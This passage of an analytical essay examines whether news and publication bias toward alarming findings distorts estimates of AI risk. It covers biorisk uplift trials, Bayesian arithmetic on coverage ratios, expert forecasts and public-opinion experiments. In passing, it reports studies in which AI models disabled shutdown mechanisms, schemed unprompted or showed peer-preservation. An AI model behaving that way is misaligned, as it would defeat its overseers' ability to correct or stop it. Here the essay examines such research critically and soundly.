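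Null results that researchers never write up probably explain only part of that difference. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports from the same study that strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null ones to be written up, and 40 points more likely to be published. If 44 of every 100 hypotheses succeeded, and all 44 successes but only a third of the 56 failures were published, successes would make up about 70% of the published results. For successes to make up 96%, fewer than two of the 56 failures could be published. Journals may reject many null papers that researchers do write, and flexible analysis may turn some failures into apparent successes. Psychologists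 may also choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports.

The effect of leaving null results unpublished depends on the kind of AI study, because a "positive" result is not always alarming. In an uplift trial, a positive result means that the model helped, so leaving out null results would hide reassuring evidence. In a test of a new safeguard, a positive result means that the safeguard worked, so the same habit would hide bad news. In research on AI's abilities, it would make AI look more capable than it is. Lee describes a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations for fluid flow, in which 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison.

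Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, partly because journals reject them and they attract few citations. They offer no count for AI, and uplift research, at least, looks different. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of early uplift studies, found that none with an internet-only comparison had detected a significant increase in risk. If researchers were hiding most of their null results, the published record should have contained more positive ones. Uplift trials are expensive and few, and some of the organisations that pay for them welcome a null result, so fewer null results may go unpublished here than in psychology.

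Secrecy can also hide alarming results. Zhang and colleagues discuss whether their own paper created an "attention hazard" by advertising that AI lowers a barrier to dangerous biology. They withheld operational details but published the finding because concealing it would have left others unable to prepare for it. Ho and Berg accept that such worries justify some of the companies' silence, but point out that companies also omit harmless details, such as the range of possible scores.

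Meta's tests of its Llama models show how hard it is to interpret a missing result. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictional biological or chemical attack, some using only the internet and others also using Llama 3. Meta calculated beforehand how many participants it needed, found no significant uplift and judged the risk of releasing the model to be low.

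Meta published much less about Llama 4, released in April 2025. Its description of the model, reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025), mentions "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" of whether the model could help attackers. This could describe another uplift trial, but Meta does not say that people took part, and it gives no figures or conclusion. Meta may have left out a null result as uninteresting, withheld an awkward result, or never run a trial. The first is the usual file-drawer explanation, but it is not the obvious one here, because a null result would have helped Meta, which had published one the year before.

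A result can also lose its audience at the next stage, publicity. This probably happened to Google DeepMind's shutdown rerun, since the team posted it on a specialist forum. RAND's final report had a press release, so it must have lost its audience later. Active Site promoted its null result without overstating it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports no significant advantage on its most demanding measure and then describes a positive trend. That is accurate, but it gives reporters no simple answer for a headline.

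Reporters then choose which of the findings they have heard about to cover, and timing can influence the choice. Fast Company Middle East introduced RAND's interim report by noting that the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto on "techno optimism" the day before. The manifesto contrasted with the report's warning, and the searches found no similar news event for the final report.

Headlines can obscure a reassuring finding that the article includes, as most headlines about the Turing Institute's November report did. The last chance to report such a finding is in follow-up stories, when reporters decide which earlier findings to mention. The October 2025 stories about shutdown, for example, left out DeepMind's explanation.

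### Who gains from finding danger

The Internet Governance Project's essayist traces the problem to the researchers. He compares them to doctoral students who will have wasted their time unless they find a statistically significant correlation. In his view, safety researchers must find danger, because danger attracts attention and keeps their work funded. He also accuses reporters of passing on interpretations supplied by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others who worry about AI. He proposes replacing the search for machine autonomy with research on how particular products cause harm and who should pay for it.

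The incentive is real, but he claims too much when he writes that none of these researchers try to measure the limits of AI autonomy. DeepMind and LASR Labs did so when they measured unprovoked scheming. Active Site and RAND published null results about dangers they had set out to study.

Ho and Berg identify the opposite incentive. A company that finds its model dangerous may have to add safeguards or delay a release, so it has a reason to test too little or underreport what it finds. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that companies declare their models safe without explaining how the test results support this. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but the company did not explain why it thought the model fell short of dangerous capability.

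Neither argument proves that anyone has hidden a result. Stein-Perlman's examples come from what companies published, and are better evidence of poor reasoning than of concealment. The essayist gives no example of a safety group suppressing a reassuring finding.

The two sides would also trust different sources. Ho and Berg suggest placing more trust in outside testers, including SecureBio and RAND, because they do not sell the models. The essayist would presumably distrust any group whose purpose is to warn about AI. If testers publicly registered each trial before running it, as Active Site did, outsiders could count the trials that never produced a report, whatever the testers' incentives.

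### Good reasons for unequal attention

One demonstration can prove that a behaviour is possible, but no number of null results can rule it out. Palisade showed that models can disable a shutdown mechanism by finding one that did. DeepMind's thousand clean runs with clearer instructions did not change that, and they could not cover every instruction a user might write. The Internet Governance Project's essayist concedes that "you can't prove a negative".

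But most of the alarming headlines claimed more than that a danger was possible. The October 2025 headlines about a "survival drive" gave a cause for models resisting shutdown, but the runs could not establish that cause. RAND's interim report likewise could not establish uplift. The asymmetry is a good reason to report a demonstration when it appears, but not to ignore later evidence about how large the effect is or why it happens.

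Weak tests also deserve less attention, and many of the reassuring ones were weak. RAND's and OpenAI's studies had too few participants to detect modest effects, and Walsh notes that OpenAI also tested only one scenario. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* adds that one outside firm ran most of the early uplift studies. Several null results from one firm are less convincing than as many from independent teams, because any flaw in the firm's methods could affect them all.

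Ho and Berg think a low score on a biology question test, the reassuring result, is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much help with the real work, but a high score is ambiguous because the test leaves out most of that work. On this reasoning, TIME's story about a model that outscored virologists rested on the less informative kind of result.

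This holds only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after it allowed the model several attempts. He also cites hacking tests by Meta, probably the ones on which GPT-4 Turbo did far better after other researchers gave it better tools. Stein-Perlman thinks this model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right, even though its test could not support it.

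Null results also apply only to the generation of models tested. In early 2024 Claude 3 Opus did not reach even Anthropic's most cautious thresholds for biological risk. About fifteen months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training acquire a biological weapon. In the company's own trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for doing so. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it.

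That figure is hard to interpret. The groups were small, and Ho and Berg point out that the internet-only group scored about 25%, while Anthropic set its level of serious concern at five times that baseline. The threshold would then be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not say whether they can.

Not all later results have been more alarming. The 2026 comparison also reports a new experiment with 527 red teams, in which overall uplift was below the researchers' threshold. Uplift for radiological weapons was slightly above it, and biology was the area of least concern. An outdated reassuring result is therefore a reason to rerun the test, and the new result may be reassuring too.

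Some reassuring findings last longer than others. Active Site's trial depended on the models of the time, and METR's article calls it a "mid-2025 snapshot". DeepMind's shutdown result is partly a finding about the test. If the instructions were ambiguous in 2025, anyone who reuses them on a newer model will have the same trouble interpreting the result. Alarming findings also go out of date, as the peer-preservation researchers found when they reran their test on Gemini 3 Flash.

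### Which gaps these reasons explain

These reasons explain little of the gap in coverage between RAND's two reports, since the interim report was the weaker test and both described the same generation of chatbots. Novelty and timing probably helped the interim report get more coverage, but a preference for alarming findings could account for some of the rest of the gap.

In the shutdown case, the lack of publicity is enough to explain why nobody reported DeepMind's post when it appeared. It is a weaker explanation for October, when some reporters were already quoting critics who blamed the instructions. But if several outlets followed the Guardian's story, they may have missed the post because the Guardian's reporter had, which could happen without any preference for alarm.

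The other cases need less explanation. The peer-preservation row cannot support a judgement until someone searches properly for coverage of the earlier scheming study. The reassuring findings on elections and jobs received prompt and wide coverage, although they had the same weaknesses as the biology results. They could not prove that an effect was absent, and they described a technology that was still changing.

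In the two cases with wide gaps, RAND's final report and DeepMind's rerun each qualified a particular story that outlets had already published. OpenAI's test, the election findings and the Yale study addressed a general fear, so editors could present them as fresh news. Palisade's October update was also a follow-up, but it renewed the alarm and got wide coverage. Similarly, health reporters rarely told readers when later research had refuted a finding.

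## How much uneven coverage can distort an estimate of risk

Coverage was clearly lopsided in only two of the AI cases, but even a modest gap can mislead someone who learns about research only from the news. Simple arithmetic can show roughly how much.

### How coverage changes the mix

Suppose that a share p of the studies on some danger is alarming, and that reporters cover alarming studies at rate a and reassuring studies at rate b. The alarming share of the studies a reader hears about is then

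pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) uses the same formula for scientific journals, where a is the chance that a positive result is published and b is the chance that a negative result is published.

Only the ratio of a to b, the coverage ratio, matters. The odds that a reported study is alarming equal the odds that any study is alarming multiplied by the coverage ratio. In the hormone therapy research whose news coverage Whiteman and colleagues tracked, 62.5% of the publications were alarming, or odds of 1.67 to 1. The alarming ones got 82% of the citations, or odds of 4.56 to 1. Dividing 4.56 by 1.67 gives a coverage ratio of about 2.7. At that ratio, if half of all studies were alarming, 73% of the reported ones would be.

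If reporters ignore every null result, b is zero and the formula gives 100% whatever p is. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found that newspapers covered none of the null results among the first studies of a question. Newspapers covered 103 later studies, only 14 of which had null results. If null results were as common among all later studies as among the first ones (43%), the coverage ratio was about 4.8. In the AI cases, the ratio ranged from about 1, for OpenAI's test against RAND's interim report, to about 8, for RAND's own two reports. At those ratios, research split evenly between alarming and reassuring or null results could have looked 50% to 89% alarming.

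Studies can also drop out at several stages, and the ratios for the stages multiply. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative, so the first rate was about 8 times the second. If reporters were then 2.7 times as likely to cover a published positive trial as a published negative one, the combined ratio would be about 21, and an even split of positive and negative trials would look more than 95% positive in the news.

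Chauhan instead measures distortion by subtracting the share of published hypotheses that hold up from the share presented as successful. For psychology, the gap is 92% minus 36%, or 56 points. Chauhan then multiplies it by rough guesses at how much AI research tools would widen it, and gets 1.22. Chauhan says this is an index and not a probability, but it is hard to interpret because a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. Multiplying odds avoids this problem because odds have no upper limit.

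### From the mix to a belief

Under Bayes' rule, a reader who sees a new result should multiply the odds that the danger is real by how many times more likely the result is if the danger is real than if it is not. A reader might start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and see ten studies, five alarming and five reassuring, each of a kind that gives the right answer two times in three. Each alarming result doubles the odds and each reassuring one halves them, so the ten cancel out and the reader should still be at 10%.

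Now suppose reporters cover 82% of the alarming studies and 30% of the reassuring ones, about the same ratio as for hormone therapy. On average, the reader hears of 4.1 alarming studies and 1.5 reassuring ones. The difference of 2.6 doublings multiplies the odds by about six. A reader who takes the reports at face value ends with odds of about 6 to 9, a probability of about 40%.

Readers hear of whole numbers of studies rather than 4.1, so their estimates vary. A reader who hears of four alarming studies and one reassuring study ends at 47%, and one who hears of four and two ends at 31%. The effect also depends on the reader's starting estimate. The same sixfold change in the odds takes someone from 1% to about 6%, or from 50% to 86%. Each report in the example is accurate, and the whole error comes from the missing ones.

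People do seem to reason this way. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid participants to estimate the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the numbers on the side they had guessed and left out some or all of the others. Participants had passed a quiz on this rule, and the correction was easy, since a hidden number was 70 on average for anyone who had guessed high. Many still averaged only the numbers on the screen. A reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut this neglect by about half, so much of the problem was that participants had not thought of them.

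### Correcting for the missing studies

A reader who knows the coverage rates can correct the distortion by dividing the number of covered studies of each kind by its coverage rate. In the example, 4.1 alarming studies divided by 0.82 gives five, and 1.5 reassuring studies divided by 0.30 also gives five. A reader who knows only the ratio of the two rates can recover the true proportion of alarming to reassuring studies by counting each reassuring study 2.7 times.

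Another way is to reweight the reports. Alarming reports are common under these rates even when the danger is not real, so each should count for less. With Nissen and colleagues' formula for a reader who knows the rates, an alarming report in the example multiplies the odds by 1.46 instead of 2, and a reassuring one by 0.37 instead of 0.5. The reader who started at 10% ends at about 10.5%.

A lack of coverage is also evidence, if the reader knows that a study took place. In the example, a study that got no coverage was probably reassuring, so the reader should multiply the odds by 0.67. In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2022) distinguish a public that makes this inference from a naive one that keeps its old belief whenever it hears nothing. They consider the naive public realistic in many cases.

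The coverage rates are hard to find out. Coverage that is 82% alarming could come from research that is 62.5% alarming, with alarming studies 2.7 times as likely to be covered, or from research that is 82% alarming with no selection at all. Telling the two apart requires a count of the studies themselves, like the Medline search for hormone therapy. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves a similar limit for scientific results. In one example, half of all true effects are negative, but researchers favour results that probably reflect a positive effect. The reported results look exactly as they would if every effect were positive and researchers reported everything, although a third of them come from negative effects.

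### Why equal coverage is the wrong target

Studies differ in how informative they are, and an alarming result and a null result are seldom equally strong evidence, even when they come from the same study design. A reporter who tries to be fair by giving alarming and reassuring studies equal coverage may therefore still mislead readers about the risk.

The weight of a result depends on the false-positive rate (the chance of a significant result when there is no effect) and on power (the chance of a significant result when the effect is real). A significant result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by the power divided by the false-positive rate. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, recommend that researchers report this ratio when they present a study's design. A null result multiplies the odds by the chance of missing a real effect divided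 by the chance of correctly finding nothing. With a 5% false-positive rate and 30% power, a significant result multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.05 = 6 and a null result by 0.70/0.95 = 0.74.

| Power of each study | A significant result multiplies the odds by | A null result multiplies the odds by | Null results needed to cancel one significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 0.74 | 5.9 |
| 60% | 12 | 0.42 | 2.9 |
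| 90% | 18 | 0.11 | 1.3 |

A null result from a low-powered study is weak evidence alone, but several together can be substantial. Five independent null results at 30% power multiply the odds that an effect is real by 0.22, a more than fourfold cut. A single null result at 90% power cuts those odds more than ninefold. Above 95% power, a null result shifts the odds more than a significant one does, which fits Abadie's argument about large samples.

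The table applies to someone who knows only whether a result was significant. A result that only just reaches P = 0.05 is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Bayarri and colleagues calculate that, under reasonable assumptions, such a result can multiply the odds that an effect is real by at most about 2.5.

Publishing one reassuring story for every alarming one is a particularly bad rule. Suppose that a danger does not exist, and that 20 studies test for it, each with 30% power and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, one study gives a false alarm and 19 find nothing. A reader who sees all 20 results should cut their odds that the danger exists about 55-fold. A reader who sees only the false alarm and one null result would instead multiply those odds by 4.4, and so become more confident in a danger that does not exist.

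*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) tests balanced reporting in a computer model. Scientists in the model compare two options, one of which is better, and policymakers learn the results from a journalist. In some runs, the journalist shares one result for each side, roughly as the Fairness Doctrine required of American broadcasters until 1987. Policymakers still move towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist shares every result. Balanced reporting never does better than sharing two results picked at random.

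A coverage ratio of 1 avoids false balance but gives a lot of space to weak null results. An editor short of space might instead cover results in proportion to how far they should shift beliefs. At 30% power, that means covering significant results at about six times the rate of null ones, which will mislead readers who ignore selection. If the danger does not exist, there are 19 null results for each false alarm, and about six of those null results must reach the reader to cancel the false alarm. Once the coverage ratio passes about 3.2 (19 divided by 5.9), the news makes a false danger look more likely on average.

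The hormone therapy ratio of 2.7 is just below that limit. At 2.7, about seven of the 19 null results would reach readers for each false alarm, and the odds would fall by about 28% rather than by a factor of 55. When the ratio is above the limit, waiting for more evidence does not help, because each new batch of studies pushes readers further in the wrong direction. Nissen and colleagues found that demanding stronger proof sometimes made their model community more likely to accept a false claim.

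The conflict disappears when studies are strong. At 90% power, the ratio that matches the evidence is about 1.3, and readers go wrong only when the ratio exceeds about 15. Frankel and Kasy find the same tension in journals. When space is scarce, it is best to publish the results that should change what people do, but any rule that depends on the finding misleads readers who take published results at face value. Journals can protect these readers and still favour precise studies, as long as they ignore what the studies found. Precise null results are also useful in this model because they guard against later mistakes caused by noisy new evidence.

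By this arithmetic, some of the null results in the AI studies should have changed people's minds very little. The odds in each row of the table compare the effect named there with no effect.

| Study | Effect | Power | The null result multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 test, with its strict correction | Experts gain 0.88 points in accuracy | About 7% | 0.93 |
| RAND's final report | Plans improve by one point | About 50% | 0.53 |
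| Active Site's trial | Odds of finishing double | 36% | 0.67 |
| Active Site's trial | Odds of finishing triple | 73% | 0.28 |

Active Site's trial is therefore weak evidence against a modest effect and fairly good evidence against a large one. Weak null results are common in other fields too. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026) describes Fitzgerald's audit of 135 economics papers that claimed a null result. Between one third and two thirds of them could not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

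### Old null results and new models

A null result on an old model is weaker evidence about a new one, and the same arithmetic can show how much weaker. Let s be the chance that the old model was already dangerous if the new one is. If the null result multiplies the odds that the old model is dangerous by f, it multiplies the odds for the new one by sf + (1 − s). This assumes that models do not lose dangerous abilities from one version to the next.

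If s is one half, a null result at 90% power that multiplies the odds by 0.11 for the old model multiplies them by 0.55 for its successor. Five weak null results that together cut the odds to less than a quarter for the old model cut them by about 40% for the new one. Significant results weaken less. Under the same assumptions, one that multiplied the odds by 18 for the old model still multiplies them by 9.5 for the new one. Alarming results need a heavier discount when developers can train the behaviour away.

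Choosing s is hard, and a study's age is only a rough guide. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 publications and found that the newest model each named was typically about nine months old when the publication appeared, but it found no basis for a standard rate of decay. A 500-day-old study can still be the best account of what happened at the time, and a 20-day-old test can mislead if it describes one product but draws conclusions about "AI".

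Medical research lags further behind. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) examined 5,775 publications that named a model in the title or abstract, and found that the average time between a model's release and the study's publication had reached about a year and a half by mid-2026. Readers often cannot tell how much to discount a result for its age. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that only 18.4% of the full papers it checked gave the date of their tests, and it estimates that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested.

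Repeating a study is the best remedy, but it isn't always possible. METR (2026) found that experienced programmers took 20% longer on tasks when they used AI tools in early 2025. It began a new experiment that August, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks their absence probably makes the tools look less helpful than they are. It believes developers gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much, so the outdated 2025 figure has no reliable replacement.

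### When the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that studies are independent, that the question has a yes-or-no answer and that researchers report honestly. Each assumption fails in at least one of the AI cases.

When studies are not independent, multiplying their weights counts the same evidence more than once. If five weak null results all share one flawed method, they may provide no more evidence than a single result, and together they would multiply the odds by 0.74 instead of 0.22. News stories are an extreme case, because the eight outlets that covered RAND's interim report were all describing one study. If that study doubled the odds, a reader who treated each story as separate evidence would multiply them by 256.

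Many questions about AI concern how large an effect is, and a yes-or-no label throws away much of the answer. OpenAI's result was null, but the experts' measured gain was 0.88 points. On the rough assumption about the spread of scores used earlier, that measurement is about 4.5 times as likely if the true gain is 0.88 as if there is no gain. Someone comparing those two possibilities should therefore have become more worried, not less. (This is the comparison most favourable to a gain, since it picks the size after seeing the data.)

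Selection also inflates the apparent size of an effect. In *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023) model journalists who report only events far from what society considers normal. Suppose values follow a bell curve with a true average 0.5 units above normal and a standard deviation of 1. If reporters cover only values more than 1 unit from normal in either direction, the reported average is about 1.1. If readers also tend to dismiss reports that conflict with their beliefs, two readers who start on opposite sides of normal can move further apart while reading the same accurate news. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that reporting generally works best when it matches the real distribution, and that a story about an extreme event should describe the wider pattern.

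Dishonest or careless analysis makes significant results weaker evidence. P-hacking, or reworking an analysis until something is significant, raises the true false-positive rate above the stated 5%. If the real rate is 25%, a significant result from a study with 30% power multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 1.2 instead of 6. In Nissen and colleagues' model, some false claims then become accepted even if journals publish every negative result. Misleading write-ups have a similar effect. Journals published three of the negative antidepressant trials as negative and another five as if they were positive.

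The calculations also hold the coverage ratio fixed, although it may change as a fear spreads. In one version of their model, Nissen and colleagues made negative results easier to publish as a claim gained support, because those results were then more surprising. The simulated community accepted far fewer false claims under many conditions. Reporters widely covered reassuring findings about elections and jobs once those fears were familiar, which suggests that something similar happens in the news.

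## What the public, experts and officials came to believe

Uneven coverage could mislead readers who simply trust the news, but few people form their view of AI from news reports alone. Experts read the studies, officials have advisers who read them, and many members of the public use chatbots themselves. The best evidence of what these groups came to believe is about experts, because some of them recorded what they expected from a trial before its null result was known.

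### Experts before and after the Active Site trial

In August 2025 Active Site described its laboratory trial to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The institute asked 77 people to guess the outcome: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives these median guesses for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

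| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' guesses fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Only four novices with LLMs finished, so the trial's estimate of their success rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. The median guess of 27% is still far above that range, so chance alone does not explain the forecasters' error.

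If alarming studies of AI and biology reached the forecasters more often than reassuring ones, that might explain why they expected too much from LLMs. It would not explain why they also expected too much from novices who had only the internet. The virologists overestimated these novices most, guessing a 30% success rate when the actual rate was 6.6%. Their median guesses imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, compared with 2.25 for the whole group, though dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate. The virologists seem mainly to have misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner, perhaps because they do it themselves. The comparison between groups is noisy (P values from 0.065 to 0.73), so the ranking of the groups may be partly chance.

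The research also pointed towards a large effect. In early 2025 the most striking evidence was that models outscored virologists on written tests. METR's author, who helped run the trial, says its result suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from such scores. Someone who had read every paper and no news coverage could have made the same mistake. Hong and colleagues, who designed the trial, planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which were further from the actual results than the forecasters' guesses. Planning figures are not quite predictions, but Hong and colleagues knew the literature well.

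Forecasters may also have been correcting for an earlier underestimate of AI's abilities. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Forecasters who remembered this had a reason to raise their next estimates, though nobody has checked whether they did. Nobody asked them what they had read either, so it is impossible to say how much of the overestimate came from the news.

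### A small change in the estimated risk

The institute also asked the 77 respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, meaning one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

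The medians are unreliable, because the write-up gives the starting median for all 77 forecasters as 0.3% in one place and implies 0.2% in a footnote, and the fall is no bigger than this discrepancy. The counts are better evidence that people lowered their forecasts, since a split of 26 down and nine up would happen by chance less than once in 100 times. Some of the movement may have come from seeing other people's forecasts, which Parry and colleagues think helped to narrow the range of opinion.

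The forecasters' other answers suggest that lowering their risk estimate by only a third was consistent, even though the result contradicted most of them. Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the risk if a later trial found that LLMs multiplied novices' success by five, from 5% to 25%. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which the write-up describes as about a doubling. The forecasters had originally expected LLMs to multiply success by about 2.25, which is close to the square root of five. If risk rises smoothly with uplift, learning that there was no uplift should therefore divide the risk by about the square root of two, or 1.4, taking it from 0.3% to about 0.21%.

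This calculation is crude, but it shows why a null result on novices cannot change the overall figure much. The definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether a chatbot can teach a beginner, and attacks by trained people, whom the trial did not test. Active Site claimed only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

Alarming evidence seems to have moved experts just as little. In the institute's earlier study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and said it would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI then did so, yet the median at the start of the later survey was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that experts' fears rise with each alarming finding and stay high. Forecasters also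 disagreed with one another far more than they changed their minds. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The result changed what forecasters expected of novices. They now expected that if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with new models, 7% of the LLM group would finish, rising to 11% by 2030. These forecasts may have relied too heavily on the null result. SecureBio and RAND later found that bad advice from the 2025 models had held many participants back, and that 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes.

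### What the public thinks

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Nearly half (48.6%) thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought so for themselves. About the same share expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial for society (25.5%) as for themselves (25.3%). Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers about risk. Young adults were the most worried, with 57.4% of those aged 18 to 25 seeing great risk for society, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over.

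People might judge their own risk from experience and society's risk from the news, which would produce this gap. But people often think misfortune is more likely to happen to others, so the gap could exist without news coverage. Eom and colleagues also found that people who paid more attention to the media, especially to news about the political or ethical side of new technology, were more likely to support AI research and its funding. One might expect the reverse if coverage mainly frightened people. This is a correlation, though, and people who like technology probably both follow news about it and favour the research.

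A survey also cannot show whether this level of concern is excessive. The phrase "risky for society" covers lost jobs, fraud and bias as well as biological weapons, and reassuring findings about one danger would still leave the others to worry about.

### Experiments with headlines and arguments

Experiments can show whether coverage changes beliefs, because researchers decide who reads what. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences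 in style would not affect the answers.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is a modest effect for five alarming headlines in a row, and the researchers measured it immediately afterward. Nobody knows whether it lasts a week, or whether the effects of such headlines add up over years. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

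Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. They found no consistent evidence that it does, and their title states this null result as a fact. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.051). In the third, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, which was far from significant. That experiment was large enough for its 95% confidence interval to exclude a fall of more than about 0.2 points. The title is therefore probably right that any distraction is small, but the second experiment leaves some doubt.

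A small poll by the research group AI Impacts came closer to testing reassurance. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the poll's four rounds with about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a severe loss of power, read one argument for worrying and then estimated it again. In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. The pollsters then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

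The results suggest that reassurance printed beside an alarming argument can outweigh it. However, AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and the comparison is between separate rounds, not randomly assigned groups. A control "argument", which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, did about as well as many of the real ones. Answers given with a slider also shifted more in both directions than typed answers, perhaps because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place. A shift of 1.3 points is small compared with these effects.

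*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a Harvard book talk in March 2026 at which the audience's median estimate of the risk rose despite counterarguments. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then put objections to him for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

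Soares could answer each objection, whereas AI Impacts' readers saw counterarguments with no reply, so who has the last word may matter as much as whether both sides appear. The two audiences were also very different, since people who choose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. The speaker helped write the study, and the question asked attendees to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. The contrast between newcomers and experts is still plausible, because people who have already heard an argument have less to learn from hearing it again.

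Beliefs about jobs moved even less. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarises an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some read that experts expected AI to be able to replace many kinds of worker by 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. The three groups given dates were together slightly more worried than the control group, but the dates hardly changed people's forecasts of when jobs would disappear or their support for policies such as retraining. Only the 2060 date raised worry significantly by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more believable than a date two years away. If so, readers discount alarms that seem exaggerated, which would limit the damage from the most extreme coverage.

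No participant in these experiments saw a null result. The headlines described AI's benefits rather than findings that a danger is small, and AI Impacts' counterarguments contained reasoning rather than data. Researchers could easily test the effect of null results directly by giving one group a news story about RAND's interim report, a second group a story about its final report and a third group both, then asking all three how dangerous chatbots are. Until someone runs this test, the claim that missing null results inflate public fear rests on arithmetic and on experiments about other subjects, such as Enke's, in which people neglected numbers they had not seen.

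Coverage could also matter in ways other than by shaping public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the headline experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding and on regulators' attention an open question. Researchers cannot easily run such experiments on regulators, so the next best evidence is what officials have written about null results.

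### A US government report that overstated a null result

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported on whether the government should restrict open-weight models. The developers of these models publish the numbers that make them work, so anyone can run them and remove their safeguards.

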